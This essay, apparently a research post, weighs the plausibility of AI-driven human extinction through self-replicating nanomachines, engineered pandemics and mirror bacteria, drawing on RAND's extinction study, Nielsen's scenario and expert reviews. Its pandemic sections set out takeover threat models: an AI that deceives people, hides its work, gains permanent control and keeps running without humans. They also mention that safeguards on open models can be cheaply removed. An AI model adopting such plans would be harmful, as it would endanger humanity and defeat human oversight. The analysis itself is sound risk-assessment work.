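Computer simulation might replace some experiments, but the most trusted methods in quantum chemistry are too slow for large systems. The computation they require rises with about the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system multiplies it by about 128, and making the system ten times larger multiplies it by about ten million. Chemists use faster approximations for large systems, but the errors in these can be as large as the energy differences that determine how a reaction turns out.

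In the Ottawa work, for example, either the carbon–germanium bond or the carbon–silicon bond can break when the chip pulls back, and the placement succeeds only if the carbon–germanium bond breaks. Using small stand-in molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated energies of 5.200 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond and 5.139 for the carbon–silicon bond. The carbon–germanium bond was therefore about 1% stronger in the calculation, but in the laboratory it broke nearly every time.

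A companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, shows how theory and experiment can work together. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team reasoned that a stronger bond inside the tool would let it remove silicon atoms more reliably, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

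Both sides can cite this result. The chemists predicted the direction of the change from bond energies and were right the first time, as one would expect if good reasoning can avoid many failed experiments. But they were correcting a tool whose behavior they had learned from hundreds of trials, and they needed more trials to find out how well the correction worked. A superintelligence might need far fewer trials, but it is hard to see how it would need none.

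AlphaFold is the usual counterexample, because it solved a problem that once seemed to require far too much computation to simulate. It learned from a very large collection of protein structures that scientists had measured over decades. No comparable data exist for mechanosynthesis, so someone would have to make the measurements first. Rintamaki reached a similar conclusion while working through the physics in *Nanosystems*. He expected AI models of molecules to improve a lot, but thought a device with so many parts would still need serious laboratory testing.

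AI could speed up the testing as well. It can now do more for scientists than it did for titotal in 2023, who mostly used it to write code and bureaucratic applications. Moriarty had suggested using machine learning to repair microscope tips and position atoms, two of the slowest parts of his experiments. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. If such systems can run many microscopes day and night, AI may reduce the time needed for laboratory work as well as for thinking. People would still have to build the microscopes, and nobody has measured how much nanotechnology would gain.

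*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that this neglect is general. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but says that people who then predict nanotechnology within a year or two have rarely worked out how hard nanotechnology is. It suggests defining one technology exactly and estimating how long a certain number of AIs with certain abilities would take to develop it. Epoch AI knew of only one public attempt to do this, which was about solar power. Until somebody does it for nanomachines, the 50% and the "probably not" are both informed guesses.

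### Competing with life outdoors

A machine that can copy itself in a laboratory might still do badly outdoors. Yudkowsky and Soares say that factories like Drexler's could double about once an hour, using sunlight and air. Many algae take ten to twenty hours, although the fastest known strain takes just over two, and some well-fed bacteria take only twenty minutes. Since the machines would not reproduce faster than all living things, their advantage would have to come from being tougher, consuming things that bacteria can't, or having no natural enemies.

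Energy requirements do not rule out self-replicating nanomachines. Making a cubic micrometer of diamond from carbon dioxide takes about a ten-millionth of a joule, which full sunlight delivers to a square micrometer in roughly two minutes. A machine that used 1% of that light would need about three hours. This estimate covers only the energy in the finished material and leaves out moving parts, repairs, mistakes and any element, such as iron, that air barely supplies.

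In the extreme case of Freitas's 2000 calculations, self-replicating nanomachines would black out the sky and consume the living world in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares now call this a middling estimate, because some of its assumptions were too cautious and others were not, and they suggest a range of three hours to thirty days. All these figures assume the machines exist and work as designed. But Freitas argued that machines growing so quickly would give off enough heat for people to notice them and respond.

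Outcompeting living things outdoors may matter less to the AI scenario than it seems. An AI that wants industry that doesn't depend on people could keep its machines in a sealed factory with purified materials and steady power, which would avoid the problems with water, stray molecules and missing minerals. The machines need to survive in the open only in the version where they drift around the world and reach everyone at once, which is the version people usually hear.

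### Six steps and three routes

Titotal wrote that "we only need one step to be unworkable" for the diamondoid plan to fail. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that even if a thousand paths fail, "it only takes one success". Both are right, because titotal was describing the steps within one plan, while Yudkowsky and Soares were describing a choice between plans.

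If a plan has six steps, each with an independent 80% chance of working, the chance that all six work is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If there are three separate plans of this kind, each fails about 74% of the time. All three then fail 0.74³ of the time, or about 40%, so at least one works about 60% of the time.

Neither result is reliable, because the steps are not independent. If reasoning can replace most experiments, several steps become more likely together, and a single plan has a better than 26% chance of succeeding. But the same dependence makes extra plans less useful, because if reasoning can't replace experiments, the second and third plans will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

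To see both effects, suppose there is an even chance that reasoning can accomplish a lot. If it can, each step has a 95% chance of working, and if it can't, each has a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but one plan now has about a 41% chance of working instead of 26%. With three plans, the chance that at least one works is about 60%, almost exactly as before, but only because the two errors happen to cancel with these numbers. If all the steps in all the plans either worked or failed together, the chance would be 80% with either one plan or three.

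The calculation also assumes that a failed step ruins its whole plan, but engineers often replace the part that failed and keep the rest. If each step could be done in three independent ways, and any of them fitted with any way of doing the next, each step would work 99.2% of the time and all six would work about 95% of the time. Parts of a molecular machine may not be so interchangeable, since a tool that works on silicon can fail on diamond, and a part that needs water can't be used in a design that needs a vacuum. The list of steps may also be incomplete. Few people reading the simulations in the early 2000s would have added restoring the microscope's tip, the step that stopped the work on diamond.

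## Engineered pandemics and why they are believed

An engineered pandemic, meaning one caused by a pathogen that people or machines have deliberately altered or designed, is much easier to believe in than an attack with nanomachines. This is partly because of evidence. Laboratories already alter pathogens, so an AI that set out to kill people with a disease would not have to invent a new kind of object. It is also because pandemics are familiar, since people have lived through one and seen others in films. That familiarity is not evidence that a pandemic can be engineered, because people would have had the same experiences even if nobody could engineer one.

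### Evidence and mere familiarity

Natural plagues are evidence of how deadly disease can be, not of whether it can be engineered, since they would have happened either way. The Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans, and the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people. These are unlikely to be the worst diseases that biology allows, because a pathogen usually gains nothing by killing its host, so natural selection has not generally favored deadliness.

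Covid-19 added only limited evidence that an engineered pandemic could cause human extinction. It showed how quickly an infection can cross the world and how slowly governments can react, and an attacker would benefit from both. But even the higher estimates of its death toll, around 30 million, come to less than 0.4% of humanity, and scientists still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. It probably affected belief mainly through the availability heuristic, since people can now easily recall a pandemic.

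State weapons programs are better evidence. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest such program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 an accidental release from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. So a government can produce these weapons in large quantities and hide the work for years. But governments normally want weapons that spare their own populations, so their programs are a poor guide to a disease intended to kill everyone.

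The most direct evidence that people can make a pathogen more dangerous comes from ordinary science. In 2011 two laboratories reported altering a virus so that it spread more easily between animals. An American advisory board asked the journals to withhold details, then reversed its recommendation, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for some research of this kind. Both sides accepted that the experiments worked and disagreed about whether the knowledge was worth the risk. Drexler and Smalley, by contrast, disagreed about whether molecular assemblers could exist at all. A layperson who half remembers the two disputes has good reason to treat them differently.

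Official planning is indirect evidence of what informed people believe. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) assessed severe pandemics for the Department of Homeland Security alongside AI, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change. Such a list is better evidence of which hazards deserve a plan than of how likely each is.

AI developers also test their models for biological misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make biological weapons. This counts as evidence, since the tests could have come out the other way, as they had for earlier models. However, the tests measure how much an AI could help a person, not whether it would attack people on its own, and a listener who has heard about them can easily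 confuse the two.

AI's help may also fall well short of what an attacker needs. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, names three technical barriers that, at the time of writing, made it very unlikely that an individual or very small group would engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It also proposes ways to tell when AI has begun to erode those barriers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, includes one skeptic's stronger argument that language models add nothing important to ordinary sources of information, because making a weapon takes practical expertise that they can't supply. That seems too strong now that developers' own tests have led them to add safeguards, but titotal's doubts about how far thinking can replace laboratory work apply here too.

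News coverage makes the disease scenario more familiar but adds almost nothing else. The summary of ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists an "unstoppable disease" first, ahead of nuclear war and a planet turned into paper clip factories. Journalists need examples that readers can grasp at once, so they would choose a disease whether or not it was the most likely method.

There is strong evidence that a skilled, well-funded group could deliberately start a severe epidemic, and reasonable evidence that AI will make this easier. None of this evidence helps much in judging whether anyone would survive.

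### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A team at RAND studied that question and published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were skeptical about AI doom. They began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilization that some people survived.

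The team looked at three dangers that people already regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not hit everybody directly or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles.

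A few hundred megatons of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year. In passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its starting hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Of the methods the team examined, this one was the most clearly capable of killing everyone, and audiences would find it the strangest. Few people outside the field have ever worried about an AI running secret chemical plants.

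The report was less definite about disease: it could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but said that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article goes a little further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He thought that someone could probably design pathogens with close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them another way.

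In all three scenarios, the team found that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that somebody might build one that had them all, perhaps without meaning to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that, according to the latest International AI Safety Report, current systems were not capable of making humanity lose control. The article also mentioned recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

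The last item on the list led Yudkowsky to prefer nanomachines to a plague, because a plague would kill the people who run the power stations and repair the servers. The report says that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Another skeptic in *Why They Disagree* bases an argument on this dependence, predicting that a powerful AI will arrive well before one that can maintain itself, so if civilization fell, the AI would die out but some people would survive.

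Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to wipe out humanity with nanotechnology, but his team at RAND didn't examine that route because they chose dangers that were already well known. Their study therefore can't be used to argue that an engineered pandemic is more plausible than an attack with nanomachines. Critics have objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep to the methods people thought of first. That's true, but it's hard to see how anyone could study methods nobody has thought of, and finding even one workable route is enough to answer the study's question.

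### What 99.99% leaves behind

Vermeer used arithmetic to show how hard it would be to cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The table extends the calculation, using a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 60%, the top estimate for the Black Death in Europe | 3.3 billion |
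| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99995% | About 4,000 |

A disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million to leave 4,000 survivors. A few thousand people scattered in ones and twos might never find each other, so a somewhat less lethal disease may be enough to cause extinction. Still, no disease in history has come close to killing that large a share of humanity.

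After a certain point, making a pathogen deadlier barely reduces the number of survivors. People survive a plague either because they recover or because they never catch it. Suppose a disease kills all but one in 10,000 of those it infects, but misses one person in every thousand. About 9 million people survive, and more than 90% of them were never infected. If the disease killed everyone it infected, about 8.2 million would still be alive. The attacker's remaining problem is mostly how to reach people in places such as ships at sea, remote islands and polar stations, which has little to do with biology.

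The RAND team recognized that an attacker might use more than one method. A disease would not have to kill over 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. Even if enough people survived the attack, a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity might still die out later. These additions make extinction more likely, but they also require an AI that still has working weapons, and people or robots to operate them, in the middle of a collapse.

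### An AI that does not have to hurry

The RAND scenarios assume that the AI has to kill everyone quickly, before the power fails or people fight back. Critics of the study replied that conquerors rarely take over a country by killing its inhabitants. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's roughly 9 million people. An AI might gain control of the world while killing a similarly small share of the population, or with hardly any violence, by manipulating and paying people. If its control was permanent, it could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else, by any method.

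This is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort from the 800,000 survivors. The disease would not have to be nearly perfect, and the power stations could keep running, since an AI in charge could keep people working until it had machines to replace them. It may also weaken the first of RAND's four requirements. The team held that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but an AI that ran the planet for centuries might crowd people out by using the land and energy for something else.

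The reply instead needs control that never lapses, which requires a separate argument. The Dutch surrendered to an army that occupied their country, but they were free again five years later. Even permanent control doesn't have to end in death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as three separate outcomes, and note that people could lose all influence over the future while remaining alive and even prosperous.

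The reply also changes the story the listener is asked to believe. Once the AI has won, disease is one of many tools and no longer the reason everyone dies. The frightening part is now a machine that governs the world and can't be removed, and people have much less experience of that than of pandemics. Defending the plague scenario this way therefore loses much of the familiarity that made it persuasive.

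### Objections and repairs in Nielsen's scenario

Arguments about an engineered plague get longer as skeptics raise objections, just as arguments about nanomachines do. Michael Nielsen (2025) gives an example in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why experts disagree about artificial superintelligence. A member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus that combines the worst features of several known ones, and to help make and release it. A skeptic then raises objections, and Nielsen repairs the story after each one. He uses the scenario to show how such arguments tend to go, not to prove anything.

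The skeptic first says that developers will train their AI to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen answers that armies, open-source groups and people who want the truth will build models with fewer restrictions. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly released model much more helpful with dangerous biology.

Next the skeptic doubts that such a virus could exist. Nielsen concedes that nobody knows for certain, but says that each of the features occurs somewhere in nature, researchers are getting better at combining them, and some animal diseases kill almost every animal they infect. Another objection is that the cultist could find everything in the scientific literature anyway. Nielsen replies that combining published knowledge is a large part of what an outstanding scientist does, and that a superintelligence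 would be extremely good at it.

Nielsen's example of a group that would want an engineered pandemic is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987 that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse and then, after failing in politics, tried to start it. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and according to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of one chemical weapon to kill more than four million people.

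Both sides can cite Aum as evidence. The cult shows that organized people with money and education have wanted to bring about the end of the world. But it killed dozens of people, something like a hundred thousand times fewer than the four million deaths that were possible in theory, and it had years to close that gap. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence that such groups have lacked. A skeptic can answer that they mostly lacked practical competence, which advice improves least.

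The last objection Nielsen considers, and in his view the best, is that society has other defenses even if all this is possible. It can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material, and use the police, intelligence services and friendly AI. He agrees that dealing with dangers as they appear has worked for thousands of inventions, and he expects it to keep working for a while. But he argues that a superintelligence might improve too quickly for institutions to keep up.

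The scenario now needs an AI without effective safeguards, a virus nobody has seen, a group willing to use it, practical skills that Aum never had, and a failure of every outside defense. *AGI Ruin* required a listener to accept about as many things. Some of the repairs make the scenario less likely by adding steps, but others add ways for it to happen, since the cult can try another company's AI if the first one refuses, and there may be other cults if one fails.

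One of Nielsen's repairs weakens the claim he is defending. When the skeptic questions whether the virus could exist, he adds that a death rate of "only" 50%, 90% or 99% would be small comfort, since failing infrastructure and war would kill many of those left. This is hard to dispute as a reason for concern, but a 50% death rate leaves about four billion people alive, and even 99% leaves 82 million, which is far from extinction. Nielsen does say early on that he will use "xrisk", short for existential risk, for both extinction and disasters that kill hundreds of millions or billions, and will separate them when the argument requires it. Listeners who don't have that definition in mind may not notice that the claim has changed.

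In Nielsen's scenario, a cultist wants the disaster and the AI obeys. Nielsen argues that this danger exists even if no AI ever goes rogue. The cultist's role makes the scenario easier to believe, because readers already know that such people exist. Someone can also be fully persuaded by it without having an opinion on whether an AI would attack humanity for reasons of its own.

### From millions to everyone

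The same shift from mass death to extinction appears in other sources. In a scenario by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a hostile AI secretly prepares an attack and releases a highly contagious and lethal virus. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes months or years, even with help from friendly AI, and meanwhile "a significant number of people could die". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimated the cost of such a pandemic at about $120 trillion, assuming a death rate like the Black Death's in Europe. The scenario resembles those given for extinction, but at that death rate at least 40% of humanity would survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses extinction and then accurately says that a single release of engineered pathogens "could kill most people on Earth", where the qualification "most" is easy to miss.

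Health specialists do distinguish engineered pandemics from natural ones. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, describes a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* that ranked 17 threats for the period up to 2100. It put natural pandemics among 15 catastrophic threats, together with smoking and air pollution. It rated only two threats as having "extinction potential", both with a low probability. These were malicious AI, including its use to create new biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. So the commission thought an engineered disease might cause extinction but a natural one would not. But RAND had concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which suggests that experts don't yet share a standard for calling something an extinction threat.

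Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a terrible disaster does not by itself imply the end of the species, because people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some can adapt. Someone who predicts extinction has to show why attempts to stop the disaster would fail, why no group would survive it, and why any survivors could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each of these steps needs its own support, and that evidence for one does not carry over to the next. Nearly all the good evidence about engineered pandemics concerns how the disaster begins.

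This may explain much of the difference in how people receive the two AI stories. The nanomachine story starts with the step that is hardest to accept, so listeners object before they have heard the rest. In the plague story, the hardest step comes at the end, after listeners have accepted several easier ones. Once they accept that an AI could cause a pandemic that kills millions, they may also accept that a pandemic could kill everyone, without noticing that this is a new claim.

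Some invented figures show how this could mislead. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a hostile superintelligence could start a pandemic that kills millions, and a 2% chance that such a pandemic would then kill everyone. The listener also thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI could build nanomachines like Yudkowsky's in time, and a 50% chance that they would then kill everyone. Each route has a 1% chance of leading to extinction, but the listener will probably call the pandemic story credible and the nanomachine story absurd, because people react to the part they hear first.

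The second 50% is higher than the pandemic's 2% because machines that needed only sunlight and air would not depend on people infecting each other, so an island that closed its harbor would be no safer than a city. The machines could also provide the industry the AI would need once people were gone. The same properties that make them so hard to believe in would let an attacker kill the last few hundred thousand survivors.

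## Mirror bacteria, an unfamiliar danger that experts came to accept

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. Nobody has made any, but if some were made and escaped, they might multiply outdoors and infect people who had never been near a patient, much as the nanomachines are supposed to. Before December 2024, few people outside a handful of laboratories had thought about the danger. Then a group of scientists described it in the journal *Science*, and within about a year and a half a UNESCO committee, a United Nations advisory board and several research funders had taken up the warning. So experts can come to accept a very strange danger.

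### Left hands and right-handed gloves

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts in the same order, but a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove. Many of the molecules in living things also have two mirror-image forms, a property that chemists call chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would have the opposite handedness. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that, with suitable food, it would work just as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied, because its parts would still fit one another. They would not fit the molecules of other living things, however.

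This matters because an immune system recognizes invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Bacteria regularly enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin and gut, and immune cells normally clear them, but those cells might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or might respond too weakly. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Outdoors, viruses and single-celled predators keep ordinary bacteria in check, and many of them also depend on molecular shape. Adamala and colleagues therefore feared that mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species, and they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

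James Smith leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the scientists founded to study the problem. He told 80,000 Hours that living with mirror bacteria could be like living in a world where people catch Ebola from trees, a pet cat or a carrot.

The mismatch would also handicap the bacteria, since much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Scientists still disagree about whether this handicap would outweigh the advantage of having few enemies.

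### From an exciting project to a warning

In 1992, after chemists reported the first mirror-image protein, a letter in *Science* warned that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life", as Smith (2025) recalled in *Opening remarks*. A 2010 article in *Wired* also raised the danger, but neither piece had much effect.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how opinion on mirror bacteria changed. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favorites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The foundation awarded $4 million that year for work toward mirror cells, and funders in China and Europe supported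 related projects. Glass later noticed that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease had attended the meeting.

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, was compiling research on catastrophic biological risks. Somebody there suggested looking at mirror life, and in 2019 the organization began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity. Esvelt grew worried and in 2022 took the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope. None could reassure him, and he said "something about it was new to every person".

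Several scientists have described how they changed their minds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he thought. Then he looked at the earlier steps of the immune response, starting with the cells that detect an invader, and found that many of those steps depend on handedness. Glass's first thought was "This can't be real." As he went through the arguments with Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy, he began to feel ill, because his work over the past 20 years might be helping to make the disaster possible. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, was embarrassed not to have seen the risk herself.

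The paper in *Science* had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, and came with a 299-page technical report. Most of the authors said they had been skeptical at first, and creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some. They thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could make them, and asked that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

These conversions are impressive, but they come from a selected group. Scientists who heard the argument and remained unconvinced had no reason to sign the paper, and nobody has reported how many there were. The method also favored the alarming conclusion. The investigators started from the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence and tried to refute it. Relman said in Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that they had been "unable to disprove the possibility". The RAND team that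 studied extinction from AI tried to refute the opposite hypothesis, that people would survive. When evidence is scarce, both attempts can fail. Dozens of specialists looked for a flaw in the argument about mirror cells, and many of them wanted to find one, so their failure is still evidence, but it doesn't show that the disaster is likely.

### Meetings, funders and official reviews

Scientists held several meetings on mirror life in 2025. After one at Asilomar in California in February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original authors reported in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. More than a hundred scientists met in Paris in June, and others met in Manchester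 and at the US National Academies in September.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. In early 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* named mirror life in its statement on the Doomsday Clock, its symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines" and warned that in some scenarios mirror life could be "a catastrophic threat to humanity".

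Most of this is advice. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium even on research that leads directly to mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, convened an international group that has been drafting policy recommendations. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges the United States to start on laws and treaties now because they take so long. In November 2026 RAND also published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues), which introduces officials to mirror life and explains how it differs from other risks. The existence of such a guide suggests that many of the people who would write the laws are still new to the idea.

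The reviews are also less independent of one another than they appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which counts Coefficient Giving among its backers, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop and, as the front matter of their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) discloses, paid for it. One set of slides for the National Academies included the complaint that a relatively small number of scientists had raised the issue without involving the wider community. The reviewers may still be right, but meetings that discuss the same technical report shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations of it.

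### Scientists who disagree

Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, how soon anyone could make them and which related research should stop, but few argue for building them.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doesn't expect them soon and isn't sure they would be a threat. He told Ornes that "this is about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race, but he wants the discussion to continue.

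Other critics focus on the immune system. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported a complaint from a Dr. Perrin that the warning did not discuss in enough depth how the immune system might respond or the many drugs that might help. Some researchers point out that certain sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognize both. A commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post about the *Science* paper, gave a less than 1% chance that a mirror copy would be a meaningfully worse human pathogen than the original, because antibodies can attack many unnatural substances. Hand started from nearly the same argument before he looked at the earlier steps.

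The most detailed scientific challenge concerns food. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from May 2026, used mathematical models of competing microbes and concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely, because they would lack nutrients and lose out to existing bacteria. The abstract of a later version says only that mirror life "might face severe limitations".

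Five people who had co-written the *Science* paper replied in July, together with a researcher at Coefficient Giving. *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026) argued that many of the models left out the main reason for concern by assuming that mirror bacteria would die at the same rate as ordinary ones. A microbe can invade if it reproduces faster than it dies. Suppose that every 100 ordinary bacteria in a pond produce 50 new ones a day and lose 50, of which predators and viruses kill 40 and other causes kill 10. Mirror bacteria, short of food, produce only 20. If they also lose 50, their numbers fall by 30% a day and they soon disappear. If predators and viruses can't kill them, they lose only 10, so their numbers grow by 10% a day and double in about a week.

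These figures are invented, but they show why both sides can be right about their own models. When the preprint modeled a predator that attacked only ordinary bacteria, the mirror bacteria could invade. According to the preprint, this would happen mainly in damaged ecosystems or where predators were unusually powerful. Agashe and colleagues replied that predators and viruses are a leading cause of bacterial death in many healthy environments, such as surface waters and living soils. The reply seems stronger on this point, though neither side has measured how a mirror bacterium would fare.

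Scientists can test parts of the argument without making a mirror bacterium. *Microbial Primer*, an introductory article on mirror bacteria, suggests studying how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients, because mirror bacteria would face the same mismatch with ordinary nutrients. Fady wants laboratories to check whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria, and thinks this shouldn't be hard. If he is right, researchers could settle one of the main disputes fairly soon, though no one can say the same of the dispute about nanomachines.

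Skeptics who study the case often seem to become more worried, but rarely certain. The blog post *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* quotes David Manheim, who had written the most detailed skeptical piece its author could find. After a close review, Manheim raised his estimate of the substantive risk to the high single digits or very low double digits, presumably in percent. That is high for a catastrophe, though he still thought it would probably not happen.

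### How the press handled the strangeness

Journalists noticed at once that mirror life sounds made up. Live Science's *Mirror life forms may sound like science fiction* acknowledges this in its headline but reports scientists' warning that the organisms could be deadly. The article calls the warning striking partly because a prestigious journal published it and a rigorous 300-page analysis supported it. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, opens with the mirror universes of science fiction and says that the idea "isn't so far-fetched after all". An article from the University of Utah, where a co-author of the warning works, starts by admitting that mirror life "sounds like an impossibility".

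All three articles use the resemblance to fiction to introduce the subject, whereas reviewers of the AI stories more often used "sci-fi" to dismiss them. This suggests that people can notice that a claim sounds absurd without rejecting it, if someone gives them a reason to keep considering it. In these articles, the reason was usually that eminent scientists were worried.

Some headlines were more alarming than the *Science* paper, which warned of lethal infections in many species, including humans, but did not predict human extinction. Nield's (2026) article on a proposed method of detecting mirror organisms is titled *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, and Ornes's title asks whether such organisms will "kill us all". As with engineered pandemics, readers can easily mistake a warning of terrible disaster for a prediction of extinction. These articles also show only how journalists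 presented the subject, and their readers may have believed much less of it.

### Why nanomachines got a colder reception

Mirror bacteria and nanomachines would both be microscopic, artificial and able to copy themselves, and nobody has built either. They differ in at least four ways that could affect how people receive a warning about them.

| | Mirror bacteria | Self-replicating nanomachines |
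|---|---|---|
| Closest working example | Ordinary bacteria, which have the same design in reverse | Living cells, which are softer and work in water |
| New steps for a specialist to accept | Few, but spread over several fields | Many, including some that specialists dispute |
| Who gave the warning | Dozens of biologists, some of whom had wanted to build one | Drexler and Joy, then writers on AI risk |
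| What they asked for | Do not build it | Give up promising research, or stop building more powerful AI |

Ordinary bacteria make it much harder to call mirror bacteria impossible. If an ordinary bacterium works, its exact mirror image should work too, given the right food. Algae don't provide the same support for a diamond-like machine. But the evidence from ordinary bacteria was already available in 1992 and 2010, when the early warnings failed. Relman told Ornes that the argument had been almost purely theoretical 20 years earlier, because chemists could make so little of what a mirror cell would need. An existence proof may therefore keep people from dismissing an idea but give them no reason to worry about it.

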